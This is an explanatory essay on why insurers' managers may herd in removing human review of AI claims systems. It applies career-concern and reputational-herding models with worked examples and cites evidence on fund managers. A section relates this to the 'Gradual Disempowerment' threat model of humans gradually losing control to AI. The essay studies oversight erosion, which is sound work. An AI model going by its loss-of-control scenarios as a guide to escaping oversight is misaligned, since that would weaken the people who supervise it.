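# Career concerns, herding and shared blame in corporate decisions to remove human oversight of AI

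## The choice to remove human review, and the manager who makes it

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to approve a refund, order stock or pay an insurance claim. Someone in each company has to decide how closely people will watch those systems. Human review, or human oversight, means that a person checks, approves or can stop what an AI system does, either before it takes effect or soon after. Delegation means letting the system make a decision that a person used to make or approve. A company can adopt an AI system without delegating to it, by having an employee approve everything the system proposes.

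Economists have long suspected that managers copy one another to protect their careers, since a mistake may damage a manager's reputation less if everyone else made it too. If so, managers may remove human review of AI because managers elsewhere have done so, even when their own evidence favours keeping it. Fear of blame could also lead a manager to keep people checking an AI system long after the checks have stopped being worth their cost.

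An insurance company might use an AI system to read each claim, compare it with the policy, and approve or query the payment. An employee then looks at every approval and signs it. The head of claims has to decide whether the company still needs the employee's signature.

### From signing every claim to signing none

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every case. The German insurer Allianz does this with Insurance Copilot, a tool for motor and property claims. The AI makes recommendations and, according to Allianz, the claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one task such as checking coverage or looking for fraud, to process claims for spoiled food. A person makes every payout decision. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, processing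 times still fell from days to hours, so a good part of the gain in speed came without removing human approval. The stakes are small, since Insurance News, a trade outlet, reports a limit of 500 Australian dollars per claim.

Sampling is a less demanding arrangement, in which the AI system pays claims by itself and employees later check a random share of them. This finds common errors but tends to miss rare ones. Suppose the system handles 200,000 claims a year, a fault makes it pay 20 of them wrongly, and employees check one claim in fifty. The chance that none of the 20 turns up in the sample is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three.

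Under exceptions-only review, people see only the claims that the system passes to them, either because its confidence is low or because the claim is large or sensitive. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in Allianz's German pet insurance in 2025. Staff handle the cases where the system's confidence is low. If the system approves a bad claim with high confidence, nobody checks it, so the protection is only as good as the system's measure of its own uncertainty. Allianz is also developing agents for motor and health claims with the AI company Anthropic, with employees taking over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases".

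Without any review, the company learns of errors from complaints, audits or its own loss figures, after it has lost the money.

One insurer can use several of these arrangements at once, as Allianz does, and figures on AI use can hide the differences between them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* (2026) cites survey data in which 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 92% of health insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it. Those percentages don't distinguish an insurer that reviews every claim from one that reviews none. A newer questionnaire from insurance regulators is more useful because it requires insurers to describe each claims system as support, augmentation, automation or a mixture, according to the trade publication Coverager.

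### What the company can lose and what the manager can lose

Removing human review saves a company money every year but exposes it to a rare, large loss. In an invented example, a company spends $3 million a year reviewing 200,000 claims at $15 each. Without review, there is a 4% chance each year that a fraud ring learns which invoices the AI system accepts and takes $100 million before anyone notices. The expected loss is $4 million a year, which is more than the review costs, so the company should keep the review.

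The head of claims weighs personal gains and losses instead. Cutting $3 million from the budget brings a bonus and better prospects of promotion, worth perhaps $40,000 a year. A fraud on that scale brings dismissal and a worse next job, with say $1.5 million in lost earnings. A 4 per cent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $60,000, so the manager keeps the review, as the company would wish. Suppose other insurers then drop their reviews, and boards are more forgiving of a failure that hits several companies at once, so that it costs each manager only $500,000. The expected cost falls to $20,000 and the manager drops the review, although the company's costs and savings are unchanged. The difference between the manager's incentives and the company's can also produce too much caution. If the fraud would cost the company only $50 million, dropping the review would save it money on average,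 but a manager who would be alone in failing still keeps it.

Timing widens the gap. The saving appears in every annual budget, but if a failure has a 4% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has about an 80% chance of leaving before one happens.

Economists call the manager's side of this calculation career concerns, meaning the manager's interest in what present and future employers will infer about the manager's ability. The standard treatment is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982). In its basic model, a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Good results today raise employers' estimate of the manager's talent and therefore tomorrow's wage, so managers work hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when judging talent, so a manager who slackened would look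 less talented.

Holmström then turned to risk, which is closer to the problem facing the head of claims. Let η be the probability employers assign to the manager being talented. A project succeeds with probability *a* under a talented manager and with a lower probability *b* under an untalented one, so its overall probability of success is p = aη + b(1 − η). By Bayes' rule, employers' estimate that the manager is talented becomes aη/p after a success and (1 − a)η/(1 − p) after a failure. Here the project is dropping the review. With η = 50%, a = 90% and b = 70%, the manager's reputation rises from 50% to about 56% if nothing goes wrong and falls to 25% if something does. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 50%.

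So the manager gains nothing on average from taking the test, and a manager who dislikes risk would rather avoid it. The formula does not include the size of the company's profit or loss. Holmström also observed that such a manager prefers projects with outside reasons for failure, because these protect the manager if the project fails. His model has one manager and no rivals, and it predicts caution, which for the head of claims means keeping the signature. Anyone who expects the opposite has to explain how other managers change the result.

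### The claim, premise by premise

The explanation usually runs as follows.

1. The head of claims can see whether other insurers still review the claims that their AI systems approve, and so can the board and future employers.
2. When a failure occurs, those observers compare the manager with managers at similar companies.
3. They think less badly of the manager if the same choice failed elsewhere as well.
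4. The difference is large enough to change the decision, so managers drop human review once their peers have dropped it.

The premise about visibility is weaker than it looks. Insurers announce their AI tools, and some, like Allianz, describe where people remain involved, but outsiders have a much harder time seeing how carefully those people check. If a board can observe only whether rivals have adopted AI, a manager can look conventional by adopting it too while quietly keeping every human sign-off.

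"Shared failure" is also ambiguous, because managers can make the same choice without suffering the same consequences. If the fraud ring strikes only one insurer, its head of claims fails alone, despite having made the same choice as everyone else. If many insurers use the same AI model and a fault in it affects them all, they fail together, and observers have much better grounds for blaming the model or bad luck.

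In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes describes a long-term investor who answers to a committee, a board or a bank. Most people consider such an investor eccentric and rash. Success only confirms their opinion, and the investor gets little mercy after a failure. Keynes concludes that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". People often omit "for reputation" when they quote this line, as Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008) do in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, a survey of herding in finance. Without those words, a remark about how committees judge people sounds like general advice. Keynes thought the unconventional investor was the one who served the public.

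*The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (Keynes, 1931), written during a banking crisis and published in *Essays in Persuasion*, defines a "sound" banker as one who, when ruin comes, is "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows". No one can then really blame him, and his excuse is stronger than the investor's because the whole trade has failed at once.

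Office workers know the idea from the saying that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's entry *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold* is from the magazine *Mini-Micro Systems* in 1978, which already called it conventional wisdom. In 1985, a Dallas newspaper described the saying as 20 years old. Some people credit it to IBM's Thomas J. Watson, but Horsfall could find no hard evidence for that in writing the mailing-list post *In memorium* (2018). People later replaced IBM with Microsoft and, during the 2008 financial crisis, with gold.

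The saying is weak evidence. It reflects what buyers believed about being fired, and nobody seems to have counted how many were. It also mixes two motives, avoiding blame and choosing a good supplier. One early user of the saying, whom Popik's entry quotes from Michael Moritz's book on Apple, adds that IBM is "thorough", which is a reason to buy from IBM whatever anyone thinks of the buyer.

### Four reasons why companies move together

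If most insurers stop having people review AI claims decisions within two years of one another, career concerns are only one possible cause. Hirshleifer and Teoh use "herding" only for similarity that arises because people affect one another. They use "clustering" for cases where everyone responds independently to the same outside event. Three kinds of herding matter here, along with clustering.

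Competition affects the decision through the company's profits. An insurer that drops review can charge less or pay claims faster, and its rivals lose customers until they do the same. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that a choice becomes more attractive to one firm as more firms make it.

Managers can learn from their rivals' choices by treating them as evidence. Suppose two insurers have dropped review. The head of claims at a third runs a trial with bad results, but assumes that both rivals ran trials with good results and that two good trials outweigh one bad one. The third insurer drops review. A fourth sees three insurers without review and does the same, though the third one's choice added no new information. This is an information cascade, in which people set aside their private signals (what they know and observers cannot see) because the choices of others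 seem better informed. The fourth insurer may not run a trial at all. Hirshleifer and Teoh point out that people in a cascade know it rests on little evidence, so a small piece of public news can reverse it.

Reputational herding looks the same from outside. The head of claims believes the trial's bad results and thinks the rivals are wrong, but copies them anyway because standing apart would look like poor judgement. Economists have worked out formally when such copying is in a manager's interest.

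Finally, costs may fall for everyone. If a new AI model makes half as many errors as the old one, human review stops being worth the wages at every insurer in the same month, even if no manager has looked at what rivals are doing.

Two thought experiments distinguish the four. In the first, insurers cannot find out how their rivals handle human review. In the second, no employer will ever judge the manager on the result.

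| Reason | Would insurers still move if rivals' choices were hidden? | Would they still move if nobody judged the manager? | What would bring review back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes, once customers left for cheaper or faster rivals | Yes | A rule that binds all insurers, or customers who pay for review |
| Learning from others | No | Yes | Public evidence that unreviewed claims go wrong |
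| Reputation | No | No | Boards that judge the manager's own evidence and reasoning |
| Common fall in costs | Yes | Yes | A rise in the cost of errors, or a fall in the cost of review |

In real cases, several of the reasons in the table can operate at once. As Hirshleifer and Teoh note, a manager who wants to look like a good decision-maker may also rely on what earlier decision-makers seem to have known. For AI, the common fall in costs is probably the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because new models reach many companies at about the same time. A finding that insurers dropped review together would, by itself, be weak evidence of herding. The evidence would be stronger if the managers with the most to fear from a bad comparison dropped review most readily, or if managers dropped it when their own trials favored keeping it.

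### Why the answer matters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Competition between companies is central to the argument, because those that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that cede control, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Accidents could slow this process if managers lose their jobs over them. If an insurer delegated too much and lost money, for example, its head of claims might be dismissed, and other managers would take note. But if a failure that the whole industry shares does little harm to managers' careers, accidents will discourage over-delegation less than one would expect, and human review could disappear even in markets where competition is mild.

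*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises a different objection. The people who control the leading states and AI companies number in the dozens, and they have strong selfish reasons not to lose control altogether. If their AI systems were truthful and did what their developers intended, those systems would warn them of the danger, and a group that small could probably agree to avoid it. This is persuasive about presidents and the heads of AI companies, but less so about a head of claims, who gives up no personal power by ending human sign-off and whose selfish interest lies in the next job. Owners and boards do have reason to care, but they act through managers, who will share their caution only if careless delegation has bad consequences for them. The notes also argue that handing decisions to a reliable AI system can be an improvement, and that refusing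 to do so can be a grave mistake. This does apply to a head of claims, who does nothing wrong by dropping review because the trials went well, even if every other insurer did it first.

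## How copying a peer protects a manager's reputation

A head of claims whose trials went well has an honest reason to drop human review. One whose trial went badly may still drop it after learning that a rival has. In Holmström's model, the manager has no rivals and would keep the employee's signature after a bad trial. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, added other managers and found that a manager may copy them and ignore substantial private evidence. This copying harms society but may not harm the manager, because the labor market judges managers partly by comparing them with each other.

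Their model concerns investment projects in general. Here the project is dropping human review, and the numbers are invented.

### Two managers and two trials

Managers A and B run the claims departments at two insurers. Each is either able or not, and nobody knows which, not even the managers themselves. Each runs a trial in which the AI system pays claims without human approval. The result, which only that manager sees, is a private signal either for or against dropping human review.

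A decides first, and everyone sees the decision. B decides next, having seen A's decision but not A's trial. Later, everyone learns whether dropping review was right. Boards and future employers then use Bayes' rule to revise their opinion of both managers, and in the model A and B care only about that opinion.

An able manager's trial gives the correct answer more often than a less able manager's. But both kinds of manager are equally likely to get a favorable result, so managers learn nothing about their own ability from the result alone.

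The model also has to assume that if both managers are able, their trials agree, even when both are wrong. In *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes able managers as observing "a piece of the same truth" while the others observe unrelated noise. Two able heads of claims would both test the AI system against every known kind of fraud, so a new kind would fool both trials. Less able managers go wrong for unrelated reasons, such as sampling too few claims or misreading the loss figures. So when two managers agree, observers have some reason to think that both are able, even after learning that both were wrong.

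### What each choice does to B's reputation

Suppose half of all managers are able. An able manager's trial is right 80% of the time, and a less able manager's is right 50% of the time. Before the trials, dropping review has an even chance of being right. Manager A's trial was favorable, and A has dropped review.

Suppose also, for the moment, that observers expect B to act on B's own trial. They then conclude that the trial was favorable if B drops review and unfavorable if B keeps it. The two managers' abilities can combine in four equally likely ways. The table gives the chance that each combination would produce the trial results that observers infer.

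| Who is able? | B drops too, and dropping is right | B drops too, and dropping is wrong | B keeps review, and dropping is right | B keeps review, and dropping is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B's reputation | 1.20/1.85 = 0.65 | 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 | 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 | 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 |

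When only A is able and dropping review is right, A's trial is favorable with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.5, so both are favorable with probability 0.4. The two zeros are there because the managers' trials can't disagree if both are able. B's reputation is the probability that B is able, which is the sum of the two rows in which B is able divided by the column total.

B's reputation starts at 0.50. It falls only to 0.46 if B is wrong along with A, because they share the blame, but to 0.13 if B is wrong alone. Being right alone raises it only to 0.53, less than being right together, because a disagreement proves that at least one of the two managers is not able, and the one who was right may have been lucky.

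Now suppose B's trial was unfavorable. B knows that A's was favorable, and since the two trials are equally reliable, they cancel out, leaving B with an even chance that dropping review is right. If B copies A, B's reputation will be 0.65 or 0.46 with equal probability, an average of 0.56. If B keeps review, it will be 0.13 or 0.53, an average of 0.33, so B copies A.

The probability that B is able is 0.33 when the trials disagree, because disagreement rules out the case in which both managers are able. The other three combinations remain equally likely, and B is able in only one of them. B reveals the disagreement by keeping review and hides it by dropping review.

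Dissent hurts B's reputation more if people admire A. If observers had put A's chance of being able at 80% beforehand, B's reputation would fall to 0.17 on average after dissenting. But B would also have better reason to think A was right, so some of the pull toward A would be reasonable.

The loss to B's company from copying A depends on the stakes. Suppose a company gains $3 million if dropping review is the right decision and loses $5 million if it is wrong. An average manager's trial is right 65% of the time, so A, with a favorable trial, expected a gain of $200,000, and dropping review served A's company well. B sees even odds that dropping review is right, so B expects it to lose the company $1 million, but drops it anyway. Keeping review is better for B's company whenever the chance that dropping it is wrong exceeds 37.5%, but with the reputations in the table, keeping it is better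 for B only when that chance exceeds about 88%.

### What observers make of a manager who copies

B drops review whatever the result of B's trial, so observers would be naive to keep inferring that result from B's choice, as they have so far. In the herding equilibrium, where everyone's behavior fits everyone else's expectations, A acts on A's trial, B copies A, and observers know that B is copying. They therefore learn nothing about B's ability from B's choice, and B's reputation stays at 0.50 whether the decision turns out well or badly.

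Nobody receives the 0.56, but the temptation to seek it makes honest reporting unworkable. The equilibrium depends on how observers would interpret an unexpected choice. If B kept review and they took this as a sign of an unfavorable trial, B's reputation would fall to 0.33 on average, so B prefers the safe 0.50 from copying.

The two managers don't share the blame equally, because observers know that B would have copied anything A did and so judge A as though B did not exist. A's reputation rises to 0.62 if dropping review was right and falls to 0.29 if it was wrong. The first head of claims to drop review therefore takes a real risk, and only the followers are safe. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a survey by Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), suggests that B's imitation also gives A cover, but it can't when observers are this shrewd.

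In the model, the result of A's trial determines whether both managers drop review or keep it. If that trial had been unfavorable, A would have kept the signature, and B would have kept it too, even if B's own trial had shown that the AI system did well alone. When many managers decide in turn, as Bikhchandani and Sharma point out, they all imitate the first, and the industry never uses the evidence the rest have collected.

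### When bad decisions rarely come to light

In the model, everyone eventually learns whether dropping review was right, but in claims handling they may not. A fault that lets a fraud ring in can go unnoticed for years, and B may have changed jobs by the time someone finds it.

Suppose that when dropping review is the wrong choice, it leads to a visible failure during B's tenure only one time in ten. Observers who see no failure become somewhat more confident that dropping review was right, but they can't be sure. Without a visible failure, B's reputation is (1.20 + 0.9 × 0.30)/(1.85 + 0.9 × 0.65), or 0.60, if B copied A, and (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40)/(0.75 + 0.9 × 0.75), or 0.32, if B kept review. After a visible failure, B's reputation is still the figure in the table, 0.46 if B copied A and 0.53 if B kept review.

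After an unfavorable trial, B puts the chance of a visible failure at 5%. Copying therefore gives B an average reputation of 0.60, up from 0.56. Dissent still gives 0.33, because it reveals everything B knows, so later news doesn't change B's reputation on average. Copying hides the unfavorable trial, and observers are less likely to find out about it when failures are rare.

Even when dissenters are right, nine times in ten nothing happens to prove it, and they are left with a reputation of only 0.32. It is even harder to show that a herd was wrong to keep review. If A and B both keep the signature, no insurer in the example pays claims without one, so nobody can find out that the AI system would have handled them well enough alone.

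Rare failures also affect A's incentives, in a way that weakens herding. Suppose A considers dropping review despite an unfavorable trial. If outcomes always become public, dropping review lowers A's expected reputation from 0.50 to 0.40. If only one bad decision in ten comes to light, A's expected reputation falls only to 0.49. A small bonus for cutting the budget would then be enough to make A ignore the trial. Observers who suspect this will treat A's choice as weak evidence, and B will lose less reputation by contradicting it. B therefore has a strong incentive to copy A only while people believe that A had good reasons.

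### Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. This appears true in the example. If able managers' errors are independent, a manager's reputation depends only on whether that manager was right, not on what the other did. B's reputation is 0.62 after being right and 0.29 after being wrong. At even odds, B's average is 0.45 whether B copies or dissents, so B has no reason to hide the trial and may as well act on it.

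Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this result depends on the even prior. Suppose people start out 60% confident that dropping review is right. A has a favorable trial and drops it. B has an unfavorable trial, which cancels out A's and returns B to 60%. Copying now gives B 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29, or 0.48, and dissent gives 0.42. B therefore copies, even though able managers' mistakes are no longer correlated and observers no longer judge a failure less harshly when others fail too.

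In this version, observers will judge B by whether B was right, so B picks the option more likely to look right in the end. This is a simpler motive than sharing blame. B's own trial isn't strong enough to outweigh A's trial and the general expectation together.

An even prior is also fragile, because every manager who acts on a trial shifts it for the next manager. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if enough managers with independent signals decide in turn, herding is certain whatever the initial prior. Correlated errors strengthen the tendency to herd.

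This result makes the direction of the herd easier to predict, because managers herd toward what people already expected. At 60% confidence in the AI system, manager B copies manager A if A drops review, but follows B's own trial if A keeps it. Above 65%, even the first manager ignores an unfavorable trial, since one trial can no longer bring the odds below even. Below 35%, the first manager ignores a favorable one. Trials therefore affect what these managers do only while opinion about the system is fairly evenly divided.

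Shared errors remain necessary in some cases, such as when each insurer faces its own question. A's experience with pet insurance may be no evidence of whether an AI system can pay liability claims at B's company. A's choice then gives B no information about B's decision, and it can influence B only if observers compare the two managers' trials to judge who is able.

Managers may also decide not to copy a peer when they have some idea of how good they are. Suppose B has private grounds for confidence, such as a good record at an earlier job that outsiders don't know about. In the original example, where errors are shared, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that B will act on the trial if B is more than two-thirds sure of being an able manager. If errors are independent, 55% is enough. The outcome is still not efficient, because some managers without such grounds will contradict A just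 to look confident, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

A strong public reputation may have a similar effect. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, built a model in which well-regarded decision-makers herd less because they trust their own signals more and can survive a bad outcome. Yan then compared stock analysts who had won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award, and the results were broadly consistent with the model. Yan notes that the prediction about reputation departs from earlier research, and it doesn't follow from the example here. If observers think a head of claims is 80% likely to be able, contradicting A would lower that to 67%, which is a slightly smaller loss than an average manager's but still a loss. The analyst results are evidence that reputation affects copying, but an analyst's forecast can be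 checked against the actual figure within months, while a head of claims may wait years for a comparable check.

### Copying to learn and copying to look able

A manager in an information cascade also ignores a private signal, but does so to make a better decision. In the classic example, as Bikhchandani and Sharma work through it, people decide one after another, and each has an equally accurate private signal and sees the earlier choices. For insurers, suppose each head of claims has a trial that is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, and that the gain from correctly dropping review equals the loss from dropping it by mistake.

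A's trial is favorable, so A drops review. B sees this and does the same if B's own trial is favorable. If it is unfavorable, the two results cancel and B flips a coin. Suppose that B drops review too, and that C's trial is unfavorable. C's result cancels A's, which leaves only B's choice as evidence. B probably had a favorable trial but may have flipped a coin, so C concludes that dropping review is right with a probability of 55% and drops it. C would also have dropped it after a favorable trial, so D learns nothing from C's choice and is in the same position C was. Everyone after C drops review, and their trials add nothing to what the industry knows.

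A cascade begins as soon as one option is ahead by two. If each manager's trial is right 65% of the time, there is a 95% chance that a cascade has begun after four managers, and a 31% chance that the cascade is wrong. A manager relying on one trial alone would be wrong 35% of the time, so following the others reduces the error rate by only four percentage points. If 25 heads of claims had pooled their results and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 94% of the time.

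Brown (2026), in *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights*, illustrates the same reasoning with a kidney transplant. A patient is fifteenth in line for a kidney. Her doctors see that the earlier teams turned it down, suspect that something is wrong with it, and turn it down too. But the earlier teams may have refused it only because their patients were too unwell for surgery or a poor match.

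In stock markets, prices can prevent such cascades. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that each purchase raises the price, until a later buyer with bad news has good reason to stay out. Dropping human review of claims does not become more expensive as more insurers do it, so in this respect the basic theory of cascades fits claims handling better than it fits the stock market.

C thinks dropping review is best for the company, whereas B, in the version of the reputation model with stakes of $3 million and $5 million, expects it to cost the company $1 million on average. Even so, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the two models produce identical choices when the stakes are equal and the signals are independent and of this simple kind.

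A cascade has a different remedy, which is to publish the trials as well as the decisions. C has no reason to object, because C wants to know the truth and loses nothing by sharing an unfavorable result. Modest public evidence may also be enough to change C's decision, since C is only 55% confident and changes course below 50%. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that early deciders could help everyone by acting on their own signals even when the odds are slightly against them. An insurer that keeps review after a bad trial, even though two rivals have dropped review, gives the rest of the industry information it would otherwise never get.

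B is a harder case. Publishing an unfavorable trial would show that B disagrees with A, so B would rather not, and a voluntary scheme for sharing results would collect mostly trials that agree with what the industry is already doing. Public evidence against dropping review would also have to be much stronger. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the reputational herd "fragile" because it rests on so little information. That seems too optimistic for the original two-manager example, where B needs to be about 88% sure that A is wrong before dissent benefits B.

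The board can remove B's motive to copy A by looking at the trial result. If the board sees that the result was unfavorable, it knows that A and B disagree, and B's expected reputation is 0.33 whichever option B picks. B then gains nothing by copying and can do what the company needs. B still loses from the disclosure, so B might prefer never to have run the trial. A board that wants honest evidence should therefore commission the trial itself, ideally before anyone knows what A has decided.

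### How far the assumptions hold for AI

The reputation model assumes that B can't show anyone the reasons for dissent. That is unrealistic for ordinary errors, because an AI trial leaves records. A head of claims who finds 60 wrong payments among 2,000 can show the board all 60. The board can then judge the evidence itself instead of guessing its quality from B's choice.

A trial can't measure the risk of rare, large losses, however. In the earlier example, a fraud ring had a 4% chance each year of finding out which invoices the AI system accepts, and no trial of 2,000 claims would reveal that. A manager who worries about this risk can offer only an argument, and an able manager's argument may sound much like a nervous one's. So the model fits best where human review guards against such disasters, and those are the cases in which removing it could do the most harm.

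Some managers also have a stake in profit, because they own shares or earn bonuses that depend on it. Suppose that being known as able is worth $1.5 million more to B over a career than being known as not able. Copying A keeps B's reputation at 0.50 instead of 0.33, which is worth about $250,000 to B. Copying costs the company $1 million on average, so the two interests balance only if B bears a quarter of that loss. A founder who owns much of the company may bear that much, but a head of claims does not.

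Giving the managers even a small stake in profits would rule out some of the model's odder possibilities. Moreno de Barreda points out that the managers' choices are cheap talk, meaning that the choices don't directly affect the managers' own payoffs, so the model also has an equilibrium in which B always does the opposite of A. Hardly anyone would expect to see that in an insurance company. The model shows that copying is possible and self-sustaining, but not that it must happen.

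Bonuses for cutting costs are less helpful than a share in profits, because B collects them whether or not dropping review was wise. A $40,000 bonus makes B slightly more willing to follow a rival who has dropped review, but it is too small to make B drop review when the rival has kept it, because doing so would cost B $250,000 in reputation. Pay that depends on beating a benchmark can strengthen imitation further. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which investment managers paid this way move closer to the benchmark's portfolio than they would if investing their own money.

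Shared AI vendors complicate the assumption about errors. In the Scharfstein–Stein model, agreement makes managers look good only because able managers agree with one another more than the others do. If every insurer buys from the same few companies and reads the same benchmark scores, the mistakes of all managers may become correlated, which need not make herding worse in that model. Yan's model, however, does predict more herding when experts have highly correlated information.

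Suppose instead that less able managers all accept the vendor's accuracy figures unchecked, so that any two of them reach the same conclusion, which is right half the time. Able managers run real trials as before. Agreement with A could now mean that both managers are able or that both relied on the vendor's figures. In the reworked table, if B's trial is unfavorable, B's reputation averages 0.45 after copying and 0.50 after dissenting, so B acts on the trial. The original result still holds if only able managers use the shared source, such as a detailed record of past failures that takes skill to interpret.

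A shared vendor has a second effect, which favors herding. When insurers use the same AI system, a fault at one is probably present at all of them, so B can learn more about its own situation from A's choice. This makes both the independent-errors version of the argument and the information cascade more relevant.

Managers with identical information can still differ in how well they carry out a decision. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005), in *Managers as Administrators*, study managers whose value lies in implementing solutions. They find that these managers may choose tasks that don't suit the problem, and that their behavior does not depend on their private information in any equilibrium where they do not randomize. A head of claims whose employers care mostly about how smoothly the new system was installed may be in a similar position.

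It is also unclear whether anyone can trace outcomes to the decision about review. If A's payouts rise after it drops review, the cause could be the AI system, the weather or the price of car parts. An insurer that keeps review never finds out what would have happened without it. This uncertainty protects managers who copy their peers and leaves dissenters unable to prove they were right, so it doesn't help B, as the arithmetic of rare failures shows.

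The model is also less convincing when a failure can be traced to one company. Suppose that both insurers dropped review and the fraud ring happened to strike only B's company. Observers in the herding equilibrium would leave B's reputation at 0.50, reasoning that B merely copied A and that the ring could as easily have struck A's company. A real board that has just lost $100 million may blame B anyway.

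## Whether failing with the industry costs a manager less

Suppose a fault in a widely used AI model makes a dozen insurers pay fraudulent claims in the same month. Each board can compare its head of claims with the other eleven, or dismiss that person without doing so. Failing alongside others protects a manager only if the board makes the comparison and acts on it. The best evidence on whether boards do this comes from fund managers, stock analysts and chief executives, because outsiders can observe their results and departures.

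### Why a board should discount a shared loss

Relative performance evaluation means judging a manager by comparing the company's results with those of similar companies. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2006) explains the case for it with a simple model that draws on Holmström. In the model, a company's result is the sum of the manager's ability, luck that affects only that company, and a shock common to the whole industry. The board can't see any of these separately, but it can see how other companies did. If they all did badly, the common shock was probably bad, and the board should allow for it.

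Let each company's result be its distance from normal. With n companies, the board's best estimate of its own manager's ability is

k × [own result − b × (sum of the other companies' results)]

where b = σ²(shock) / [σ²(ability) + σ²(luck) + (n − 1) × σ²(shock)]. Each σ² is a variance, which measures how widely that component ranges, and k is a positive constant. The more the common shock varies, the more the board should subtract.

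Suppose the profit margins on claims at eleven insurers vary with the manager's ability (a standard deviation of 1 percentage point), the company's luck (1.73 points) and a shock common to the industry (2 points). One insurer's margin is 4 points below normal. If the other ten had a normal year, its board should lower its estimate of the manager's ability by 0.92 points. If all eleven are 4 points down, it should lower the estimate by only 0.08 points. With just one other insurer for comparison, the reductions are 0.67 and 0.33 points, because one company's result is weaker evidence than ten of whether there was an industry-wide shock.

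A board that reasons like this filters out nearly all of the effect of industry-wide shocks when it judges a manager. It should therefore force out no more managers in bad years for the industry than in good ones, a prediction researchers can test.

In the herding model, observers judged managers partly by whether their choices agreed. Here the board looks only at results. So employers might protect the conventional manager by punishing unusual choices more than the results alone would justify, or by forgiving bad results that others share. The evidence on the first comes from fund managers and analysts, and the evidence on the second comes from chief executives.

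### Young fund managers with unusual portfolios

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 managers of American share funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager lost the fund and was not managing more money the next year. By this measure, 15.5% of managers were terminated each year. Chevalier and Ellison acknowledge that some of them will have left by choice.

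Performance here means the fund's return above or below what its exposure to the stock market would predict. For a manager of average age, about 44, performance ten points worse than the average manager's raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. One explanation is that employers know less about young managers, so each result changes their opinion more. Another is that older managers have become entrenched.

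Among managers under 45, each percentage point of return below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above the market lowered it by only about 0.3. A failed gamble therefore hurts a young manager's job security much more than a successful one helps it.

Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether employers punished managers simply for holding unusual portfolios. They compared managers with similar returns and measured how much each portfolio's industry mix, fund-specific risk and exposure to the whole market differed from the average for funds of the same type. The table shows how many percentage points the annual chance of termination rose when a portfolio was one standard deviation more unusual.

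| Manager | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual fund-specific risk | Unusual exposure to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailing the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, beating the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, trailing the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, beating the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only the 4.5, the 5.5 and the 2.7 are statistically distinguishable from zero. All three concern managers who did badly, so the clear finding is that these managers were more likely to be terminated if their portfolios were unconventional. The added risk is moderate. For a manager in the mid-thirties, the ten-point shortfall itself adds about 14 points to the chance of termination, and the unusual portfolio adds roughly a third of that.

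Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, is the best-known case. He beat 80% of growth funds in 1995 while heavily invested in technology shares, then moved into cash and bonds and trailed the market by six points in 1996. The New York Times, which Chevalier and Ellison quote, said the cause of his trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

Younger managers behaved as if they understood the penalty. A manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm, and the gaps on the other two measures were similar.

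This evidence should be applied to a head of claims with caution, for two reasons. A company that sells a growth fund has promised its customers a style of investing, and it may punish a manager for an unusual portfolio because the portfolio breaks that promise. Insurers seldom promise their customers anything about who approves payments. The study also measures performance against the market, which removes most shared losses from the analysis, so it provides little evidence on whether employers forgive them. There is some sign that employers don't forgive them completely, since terminations were least likely in 1993, the fund industry's best year of the three, and most likely in 1994, its worst, although in the basic estimate the difference could be due to chance.

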